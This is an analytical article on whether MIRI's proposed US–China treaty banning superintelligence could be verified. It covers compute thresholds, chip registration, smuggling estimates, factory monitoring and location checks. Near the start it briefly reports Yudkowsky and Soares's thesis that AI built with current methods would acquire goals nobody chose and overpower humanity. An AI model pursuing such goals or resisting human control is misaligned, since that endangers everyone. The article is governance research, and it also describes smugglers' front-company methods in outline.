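# Objections that MIRI's proposed ban on superintelligence could not be verified

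## What MIRI proposes and what inspectors would have to establish

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares argue that governments should jointly stop the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft international agreement to do this. Under it, the United States and China would give up a technology that both are racing to develop. The two countries are rivals with little trust in each other, and neither has much reason to sign unless it can find out whether the other is cheating.

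The case for the agreement comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Kraus (2025) sets out the reasoning in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal outlet Lawfare. Engineers build a modern AI system by running an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers how the system will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this process to produce machines with strange goals that nobody chose, and expect humanity to lose any conflict with those machines. Kraus finds the thesis unproven but adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

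*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the text of the agreement and its drafters' commentary. If the thesis is right, a halt in one country only changes who builds superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. A halt by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years, until the next competitor caught up. No one knows at what point a system becomes dangerous. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, one of the drafters, compared this to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. MIRI therefore wants development to stop now, everywhere, and not to resume until researchers can build such systems safely, which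 its Technical Governance Team says could take decades. The checks would have to work for that whole period.

### The rules

AI chips do two broad kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model by repeatedly running data through it, measuring its errors and adjusting its internal numbers. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The agreement mainly targets training and lets people keep using existing models. It measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation.

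The agreement bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold. Before starting a run between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report it, along with its code, data and estimated size. American and Chinese inspectors on site must then both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. The agreement allows for exceptions, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

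The agreement separately bans post-training, the further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP. It counts all training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so this lower limit applies to any attempt to improve existing systems.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times what the agreement would permit, and by Scher and colleagues' count between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by the middle of that year. They chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because improving methods get more capability from each operation. Other proposals for a halt set higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, reports a limit of 10^25 FLOP proposed by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues,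 and one of 10^27, a thousand times MIRI's, proposed by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and separately by Anthony Aguirre. MIRI's lower limit gives a wider margin of safety but makes the inspectors' work harder, since a much smaller and cheaper installation is enough to break the rule.

Inspectors cannot measure FLOP from outside a building, so the agreement also regulates hardware. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents is a "covered chip cluster". Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares a cluster of that size to one a well-funded university laboratory might own. States have 120 days to register every covered cluster and bring it into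 a declared facility open to inspection. Owners keep their chips and may still use them for permitted work.

Chips in different buildings still count as one cluster if a link faster than 25 gigabits per second joins them or if they are networked to work on the same job. The definition counts processing speed but not memory, which matters when someone tries to train across many small sites. The figure of 16 is a compromise. Scher's earlier draft set the limit at eight H100s, and he and his colleagues say it may have to return to eight.

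The agreement also requires monitors to follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory where monitors cannot do this must stop making the chips. It restricts research that would make general-purpose AI markedly more capable or cheaper to train, or that would help people evade the monitoring.

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, governs the scheme by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council coordinates the inspections and revises the thresholds as the technology changes, subject to a veto by either country.

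### How long a breach takes

The limit on hardware affects how long a violator would need to exceed the limit on training. Scher and colleagues assume that a violator uses 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and gets half of the theoretical performance. These two adjustments cancel out, so 16 chips deliver about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second and need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP. The Strict Threshold is a hundred times higher and would take two years to reach. The drafters call these assumptions realistic but optimistic, meaning that a real violator would probably be slower.

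The table extends the calculation to other cluster sizes. The times to 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are rounded from Scher and colleagues' figures, and the times to 10^23 follow from them.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP (monitoring starts) | Time to 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (training ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours |
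| 1,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 16 | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 1 | 117 days | 3 years | 32 years |

Inspectors have to find a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips or more before the violator switches it on, because it could reach the Strict Threshold within two weeks. They have two years to find a cluster of 16 chips. The drafters' timetable for locating the smallest covered clusters, those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, is also two years, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the treaty text. A cluster of 100 chips could reach the threshold several times over in those two years.

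The post-training ban looks even weaker. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using powerful models whose weights are already public, but they think it is feasible to prevent large modifications. Yet 16 chips, which owners don't have to register, could exceed the 10^23 limit in about ten weeks. For small owners, the rule therefore depends much more on legal compliance and informers than on counting chips.

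### Three jobs for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever enough computing power exists to violate an agreement, that power must be under control. They conclude that inspectors must prevent the misuse of registered chips, ensure that newly made chips are registered, and find hidden chips.

For registered chips, success means no monitored facility breaks the rules. Inspectors can live on site, install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they are still in doubt, they can have the facility's power cut.

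New chips are also fairly easy to monitor, because so few firms make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Monitors can follow chips out of a handful of factories, and production can be halted as a last resort.

Inspectors have no such fallback for hidden chips, because nobody can switch off a machine that nobody has found, and smaller sites leave fainter traces. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect finding hidden chips to be the first of the inspectors' tasks to fail if dangerous AI comes to need less hardware. They also point out that if every new chip is registered, the hidden stock can only consist of chips that existed when the agreement began. Scher and colleagues put the useful life of an AI chip at only a few years, so a stock that nobody can replenish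 should lose much of its value well before a halt of several decades is over. Successfully tracking new chips would thus remove much of the need to find hidden ones, though only after some dangerous early years.

Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme covers only part of the agreement. It covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards. They set aside legal and political obstacles and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The scheme also doesn't cover limits on research, since a researcher may need very little hardware to work on a new idea.

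### The objections

Five objections concern whether inspectors could do these jobs. Smugglers may supply chips to owners who never register them. A violator may spread training over many sites, each too small to attract attention. Better methods may reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous system to below the agreement's thresholds. A government may run a secret project under military guard. And the United States and China may distrust each other too much to admit inspectors or accept their reports. Under the draft, either country can block a short-notice inspection, because the council must approve each one by consensus.

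Prominent critics of a ban have mostly argued about issues other than verification. Kraus mentions the book's proposed treaty as one response that public alarm might produce, and suggests that less drastic measures could also be valuable, but he does not question whether inspectors could verify it. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects to how intrusive and forceful enforcement would be. It describes the book's programme, which includes oversight of anyone with more than eight top-end chips and air strikes on rogue data centres, as "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" that would put society on a permanent wartime footing. This objection would apply even if the checks worked perfectly, but it still matters for verification because a public that resents intrusive searches will tolerate fewer of them.

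Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, raised a different objection in response to a public letter that called for a ban on superintelligence. Marketing AI Institute reports that his central question was how anyone could prove a superintelligence safe without first building one. On this view, a ban would eventually require an officially sanctioned place to build what it forbids. This is a real difficulty, but it concerns how a halt ends. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions.

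The strongest doubts about verification come from people who want a halt or study how to enforce one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips becomes intractable as dangerous clusters get smaller. Scher told his audience that small data centres would be hard to find, and he called verifying a research ban "one of our big question marks". He also described how the scheme could fail if each power, knowing that inspectors were coming, hid a few chips and some of its best scientists.

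### When an objection succeeds

To establish that the ban could not be verified, critics would have to show that a violator could hide enough computing power, for long enough, to obtain what the ban forbids. Showing that someone could cheat is not enough, because some cheating goes undetected under every arms control treaty.

The ban is ultimately meant to prevent superintelligence, and a training run slightly over 10^24 FLOP would not produce it. With the methods of 2025, such a run would yield a model weaker than dozens that already exist. The Strict Threshold is set well below the presumed danger, and how much a given leak matters depends on the size of that gap, which nobody knows. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous system needed 10^26 FLOP. Training it would take two centuries on 16 hidden chips, a little over three years on 1,000, and less than four months on 10,000. On those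 numbers, a smuggler with a few dozen chips could not build a dangerous system in any practical amount of time, but a state with 10,000 concealed chips could.

Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of improvement in methods that cuts the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that rate continued for three years, the 1,000 hidden chips would need about six weeks to reach the same capability. A number of hidden chips that is harmless at the start of a halt can therefore be fatal later, so the objections have to be weighed together as well as individually.

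A ban on superintelligence would need better verification than nuclear treaties did. The START I treaty of 1991 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 deployed warheads each, so a few dozen hidden ones would have changed very little. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the consequences of building superintelligence, even one successful violation would be too many. Anyone who believes they are wrong, and that the machine would obey its makers, would have an enormous incentive to cheat and be the only one to build it.

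MIRI does not claim that verification would be perfect. On the book's website, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* says the aim is to make evasion "difficult and costly". Scher and colleagues accept that people could reach 10^22 FLOP on undeclared chips, and that methods may still improve somewhat despite the research ban. They want the Coalition Technical Body to track that progress and tighten the thresholds in response. They also concede that world leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and racing openly.

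Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) claim that the whole scheme would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warn that advances in AI could weaken it. They first wrote this in November 2025 and kept the same wording when they published the agreement in conference proceedings in July 2026, after eight more months of new chips and better methods.

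## Counting the world's AI chips and stopping smuggling

The count in MIRI's agreement starts with owners of covered clusters declaring them to their own government. The government then gives the Coalition Technical Body a register of the chips, with their location, type, quantity, serial numbers and network links, and updates it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wants to move registered chips, even within one country, must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors may watch the move. Broken chips stay on the register until inspectors have certified their destruction, since someone could otherwise repair them and run them elsewhere.

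Declarations only cover chips whose owners are willing to declare them. To find the rest, Scher and colleagues would compare the register with several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from firms such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo that build the chips into servers. Investigators could then question any buyer who appears in the sales records but not in the register. The drafters expect that even classified government programmes bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Domestic authorities would see the complete records, while foreign inspectors might check only samples. This is a real weakness, because a sample will expose careless bookkeeping but could well miss a few entries that a government has doctored.

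Private owners would have some reason to register their chips. A registered chip keeps much of its value because it can still run existing models, and governments may buy chips outright or offer subsidised electricity in a monitored building. A ban on all use would make chips worthless to owners who obeyed it, which would probably push a great many onto the black market.

### How far the records reach

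Researchers without any treaty powers have already used this method to trace most of the world's frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million such chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

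They write "chips" but almost certainly mean H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives Epoch's total as 20 million H100-equivalents in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Epoch has also said that 660,000 H100-equivalents made up roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. Manufacturers have shipped many more chips since then, so a count that began now would start higher.

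Knowing who owns a chip is different from knowing where it is. Epoch identified buildings that hold about 3 million H100-equivalents, only 15% of the total. It looked only for very large sites, using building permits, company documents and satellite images, so a search with legal powers would find many more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a dataset of more than 500 systems compiled from public sources, covers an estimated 10 to 20% of the total.

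Under the drafters' timetable, inspectors would start with the largest sites and work down.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline | Main ways to find it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | Declarations, sales records, satellite images, electricity supply |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | Declarations, sales records, interviews with people who build and maintain data centres |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | Declarations, police stings, black-market monitoring, sales records (less reliable) |
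| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | Declarations, police stings, black-market monitoring, informers |

Smaller sites are much harder to detect from their power use and cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images, while a site with 1,000 has chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. Below that size, counting chips depends mostly on records and informants.

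Scher and colleagues expect the early deadlines to cover most of the world's chips, because a small number of huge sites hold the majority. To estimate how quickly, they fitted a curve to the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. That dataset includes only systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. The leaders now contain more than 100,000 chips, so the cut-off for recent years is above 1,000 chips. The curve is therefore reasonable evidence about large sites, but it is little more than extrapolation for clusters of 16 to 1,000 chips, which inspectors would have the most trouble finding.

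### Smuggled chips

Sales records don't show who ends up with the chips when the first buyer is a front for someone else. The best-documented example is smuggling into China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia could still sell slightly weaker versions there until October 2023, when American officials blocked those sales too. According to ChinaTalk, large-scale smuggling began in 2024.

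Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) collects allegations from court cases and press investigations. These allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025. Two cases make up about 90% of the total.

The larger case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. The US Justice Department indicted several of its employees and arrested an executive. Prosecutors accuse the employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-based servers to a front company, which passed them on to China through brokers. According to the indictment, the front company had nowhere to store or use so many machines. Epoch estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. Prosecutors specifically claim that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025, though other passages in the indictment suggest that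 at least half of the $2.5 billion total reached China. The US Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public, so officials may know of other schemes missing from Epoch's list.

The second case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Bloomberg reported the gap of 50,000 chips, which Epoch converts to 111,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has shown that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did. Still, the episode is the closest thing so far to a trial of the treaty's method. Comparing import records with the equipment on site showed that more than a third of the chips were missing, but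 it didn't show where they had gone.

Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and much smuggling presumably goes undetected. Epoch therefore estimates the total in two ways. The first starts with the alleged diversions, discounts them for error, and divides by the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch assumes that this share is between 10 and 80%, with a middle value of 25% (a footnote gives the range as 10 to 60%). It bases the middle value on research into tax evasion, where authorities detect about a quarter, and corporate fraud, where they detect about a third. Epoch thinks chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

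The result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If, for example, 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the true total would be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10%, 520,000 at 25%, and about 163,000 at 80%. Epoch's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that spread comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured.

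Epoch's other estimate starts from reporters' counts of sellers in the Chinese market. Epoch multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one sells in a year, which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median result is 700,000 H100-equivalents. Combining the two simulations gives a median of 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

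Two earlier estimates are lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated how many chips smugglers moved in 2024. ChinaTalk started from their figure and added a simulation for 2025. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
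| CNAS, as converted by Epoch | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | about 140,000, taken from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Much of the difference comes from assumptions about which chip models were smuggled. Epoch assumes a larger share of newer, faster chips, so its estimate exceeds the other by more in H100-equivalents than in number of chips. The estimates overlap largely because ChinaTalk reused the CNAS figure and Epoch modelled its market estimate on the CNAS method. A single piece of news can also change them substantially. When the Supermicro case became public, ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 by 30% from 240,000. Scher and colleagues' own rough guess of 100,000 to 1 million smuggled H100s is about as precise as the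 evidence allows.

### Cases since the spring of 2026

Prosecutors have kept finding new smuggling schemes. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The nine included Supermicro employees and a senior Nvidia manager, whom prosecutors called the central figure. It was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee for illegal exports. If each server held the usual eight chips, the shipment was equivalent to perhaps 2,500 H100s, enough to pass the Strict Threshold in about five days. Dent (2026), in *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*, points out that illegal exports are apparently continuing even though the United States has relaxed its restrictions.

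American cases involve larger sums. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) reviews prosecutions filed between November 2025 and October 2026, in which eleven people face charges and two have pleaded guilty. At the prices in Epoch's list, $974 million would buy roughly 40,000 to 55,000 H100-equivalents, though Epoch had already counted at least one of these cases.

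According to Faisal, the method hardly varies. A front company with a respectable name places the order and lists a false customer in the documents, and middlemen in Southeast Asia then send the goods on to China. The US Commerce Department has responded by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to five countries, with an exception for some businesses with American headquarters, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). However, being based in the United States does little to guarantee that a company won't pass chips on. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies based there had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

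### Would a treaty leak in the same way?

The smuggling of US chips into China does not show that inspectors would be unable to track chips under a treaty, because the export controls are one-sided and China has no reason to enforce them. Chinese law does not forbid the resale of these chips, and traders advertise them openly. Epoch notes that in the summer of 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors that claimed to have them, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that did. If China signed an agreement and meant to keep it, Chinese police could use the same advertisements to find the sellers. Many of the buyers are ordinary companies that want to run AI models, which the agreement would allow. They would have little reason to stay hidden if the government promised not to punish them for how they got the chips.

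The checks would also be different. In the cases Faisal describes, the front companies bought the chips legally and diverted them later, after officials had largely stopped looking. Inspectors under the agreement would follow each chip until it was in a declared building, then keep returning, because a single inspection may not prevent diversion. Epoch's list of alleged diversions includes an order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company, which was large enough to trigger a compulsory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff.

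Inspectors would also depend less on chip sellers to watch for smuggling. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that in November 2026, 15 national security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept supplying customers after receiving evidence that they were sending chips to China. Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Whether or not Nvidia did so, a company that profits from each sale is a poor choice to police its customers, and the agreement would give that job to inspectors who don't sell chips.

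All this assumes that the government wants the treaty to work. A government that had decided to cheat would enforce it no better than China now enforces American export law. It could also do things that private smugglers cannot, such as issue genuine customs papers for false shipments or post soldiers outside a warehouse. It might not need to smuggle in more chips. Hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents are probably in China already, but sales records list them under companies in other countries. If Beijing left some of them off its register, those records would contain little evidence of the omission.

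China would worry instead that the United States was hiding chips it already had. By ChinaTalk's estimate, Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips they rent abroad, and the United States presumably has some access to most of the rest. If American officials held back 1% of 17 million H100-equivalents, they would have 170,000 without smuggling any.

The record of chip smuggling is therefore weak evidence that a treaty would fail if both governments enforced it. It is much more useful for estimating how many chips a dishonest government could already have when the treaty starts.

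### Following new chips out of the factory

Even if inspectors miss some chips in the first count, they can keep the number of uncounted chips from growing by monitoring the production of new ones. Under the agreement, this monitoring would begin with the manufacture of a chip's parts. An AI chip consists of a logic chip, which does the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. A packaging plant joins the two, and other firms test the result and mount it in a server. Monitors would cover each of these stages, along with key supplies such as lithography machines.

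Very few companies can carry out the key steps in making advanced AI chips. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make all the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC dominates the type of packaging that the leading AI chips need, and Scher and colleagues think that only two or three of its plants can run the process used for most current AI chips. Inspectors could watch the production lines with cameras, check that the number of logic chips matches the number of memory stacks and finished products, and confirm that faulty parts are shredded. To hide a batch, a manufacturer would have to falsify the figures at several stages, and usually at more than one company.

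The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a partial precedent. For up to thirteen years, inspectors at the gates of former missile factories could weigh and sometimes x-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. Chips are harder to monitor because they are small and nobody can tell what one does by looking at its package. But an expert who can examine the design can readily tell an AI chip from a phone chip by its large memory and its circuits for multiplying matrices, so monitors could leave most of the ordinary chip trade alone.

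Taiwan is an awkward case, since TSMC is Taiwanese and China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

The agreement also lets the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year, so that no country can build up a large legal stock and then withdraw. Members may sell chips to each other fairly freely, but they need the whole council's consent to sell chipmaking equipment, because a chip lasts a few years, while a factory keeps making more. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. They think it might become possible if simpler chips were enough for dangerous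 AI, but even then a factory would be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

### Chips made in China

China's own chip industry is the weak point in this scheme. The firms that make monitoring easy are in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands. A Chinese production line that doesn't depend on these firms does not appear in their records, so outsiders would have to rely on Chinese records or on their own inspectors inside Chinese plants.

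ChinaTalk has tried to add up Chinese AI chip production through roughly the end of 2025, using company reports and Epoch's data. Huawei accounts for most of it. From early 2024, it produced about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C, together equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. Alibaba's chip unit is second, with 470,000 much slower chips equivalent to about 70,000 H100s. With Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and several smaller makers, the total reaches about 904,000 H100-equivalents, twice ChinaTalk's estimate for smuggling. Huawei alone averaged about 350,000 H100-equivalents a year, so 2026 would have added at least that much even if production had not grown.

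The 90% interval around the total runs from 560,000 to 1.1 million. The total is uncertain partly because nobody outside China has thoroughly tested whether Huawei's chips perform as advertised, and partly because the number of chips is itself uncertain. Several of the chipmakers plan to go public, and their prospectuses should give better figures.

Slow chips also make more work for inspectors, who have to track more of them for the same amount of computing power. ChinaTalk's 904,000 H100-equivalents are about 2.4 million physical chips. The agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would let an owner keep around 100 of Alibaba's chips without registering them, or around 100 of Nvidia's H20s. The H20 is a deliberately weakened chip, and Nvidia legally sold China about 1.5 million of them. Allowing 100 unregistered slow chips is not a loophole in itself, because they can do no more training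 than 16 fast ones.

ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports, smuggling and domestic production imply a total of about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China. One independent check on that total is a Chinese government speech from March 2026, which a reader pointed out in response. The speech put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025, which is 1.6 million H100-equivalents if officials were counting 16-bit operations. It is encouraging that the two totals are close, although the speech may have used a different standard. The speech also suggests that Beijing already keeps some kind of tally, which would make it easier to demand a prompt declaration.

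To count the chips China made before the agreement, inspectors would have to reconstruct each factory's output from its records of silicon, memory and electricity, and interview the staff. They could do this if China gave them access to the records. Without that access, American analysts' estimates would be uncertain by several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, even if no one had tried to hide anything.

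### Location checks and informers

Chips could help verify their own location. In the usual proposal, a server in a known place sends a chip a random number, and the chip returns it with a digital signature that only that chip can produce. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to travel both ways. The chip's owner can make it seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

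This is accurate enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia has not been moved to Beijing. Regular checks would have raised suspicion about Megaspeed's missing chips as soon as they stopped responding from the right region, instead of when someone went to count them. The method cannot locate a chip that has stopped responding, however. Inspectors would know its serial number but would still have to search for it.

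Location checks would also arrive too late for the first count. Scher and colleagues say that today's chips lack the necessary software, that owners could decline to install it, and that the chips' security would probably not withstand a determined state. They propose bundling the software with essential security updates, which should work on companies and hobbyists. For mechanisms that could resist covert tampering by a capable government, they cite an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that development would take two to five years, and say they know of no significant progress since that estimate appeared in 2024. Once inspectors had tracked down the existing chips, fitting them with such devices might take another one to two years. Location checks would help keep a completed inventory accurate, but China would have to build them into Huawei's chips as well as accept them in Nvidia's.

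Rewards for informers could work sooner. Large diversions need a lot of people to sign the orders, forge the papers, relabel the crates and install the machines. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over just 130 servers. At around $25,000 per H100-equivalent, even a stock of 1,000 is worth $25 million, so a government could make an informer rich for less than the chips are worth. Such a reward ought to appeal to brokers and shipping clerks, who take part for the money.

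A reward will appeal less to an engineer on a secret state project, who would have trouble collecting it and might go to prison for trying. Scher and colleagues rely more on conscience to motivate such people. They argue that governments would only sign an agreement like this if fear of AI were widespread, in which case some of the staff on a secret project would share it. They rate informers as only somewhat useful for a government's search of its own territory but very useful for foreign inspectors, who have few other sources inside the country. That seems right for a project that needs hundreds of staff, but less so for a few thousand chips in a guarded warehouse, which need far fewer.

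### How many chips would stay hidden

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI. The group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. With a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% is 300,000. But the essay also applies the percentage to China's chips alone, and 1.5% of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China is only 27,000.

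The larger figure seems to be the one the forecasters had in mind. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes their estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4% of the whole world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% interval, and it assumes that China begins a year before the deal and that both sides act competently. With a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the range is 20,000 to 280,000. A remainder of 300,000 is therefore close to the top of the forecasters' range. Scher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 would escape monitoring, including gaming cards that somebody had bought up and modified, but he stresses that nobody knows.

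These numbers are hard to reconcile with the smuggling estimates unless China cooperates. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the supposed remainder. Even if every other chip were registered, inspectors would still have to find more than half of the smuggled ones to get down to 300,000. On Epoch's upper figure of 1.6 million, they would have to find four-fifths. Chinese production is also uncertain. The ends of ChinaTalk's interval are 540,000 H100-equivalents apart, which is more than the whole of Scher's range.

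Some missing chips would pose almost no threat, such as 50 that an honest owner has forgotten in a university basement. Smugglers have sold many others in lots of a few dozen or a few hundred to buyers all over China. To use these together, a government would have to gather them quietly, combine different models and keep them running without help from Nvidia, which does not service smuggled chips. If it managed this with 300,000 H100-equivalents, they could pass the Strict Threshold in about an hour.

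The later the agreement is signed, the more computing power could stay hidden, even if inspectors are equally thorough. The AI Futures Project's median estimate for a secret Chinese stock, before any detection, is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This is much higher than the other figures because its scenario takes place later. It assumes a world stock of about 200 million by the start of 2029, so 1.5 million would be only 0.75% of the total. The same percentage of the stock at the end of 2025 would be about 150,000, a tenth as much.

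## Checking what registered chips are used for

A registered data centre may run existing models but not train better ones, apart from small approved training runs. Counting its chips doesn't show which it is doing, because most of them can do both jobs, and both consist of the same basic arithmetic. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inspectors do have one advantage, since they know who owns the chips and the owner has agreed to cooperate.

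The owner also has secrets to protect, because anyone who could copy the code and the model weights (the numbers that training produces) could run the system themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a government might one day guard this information as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons. They assume the violator is a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating, and they want checks that would make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long.

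A proposed method called compute accounting would combine several checks. The chips' owner keeps a log of what the chips did, and inspectors confirm as much of it as they can. The owner then has to show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a violation.

MIRI's low limit on training makes it hard to check what registered chips are used for. If inspectors confirm 99% of the chip-hours in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the other 1% equals the output of 1,000 chips, which could reach the Strict Threshold in 12 days. To make reaching it take a year, inspectors would have to confirm all but about 0.03% of the chip-hours. Unconfirmed time spread over 100,000 chips is harder to use than 1,000 chips in one room, so inspectors could probably miss more than that. They could miss a hundred times as much if a dangerous system needed 10^26 FLOP.

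### Power cuts, inspectors and cameras

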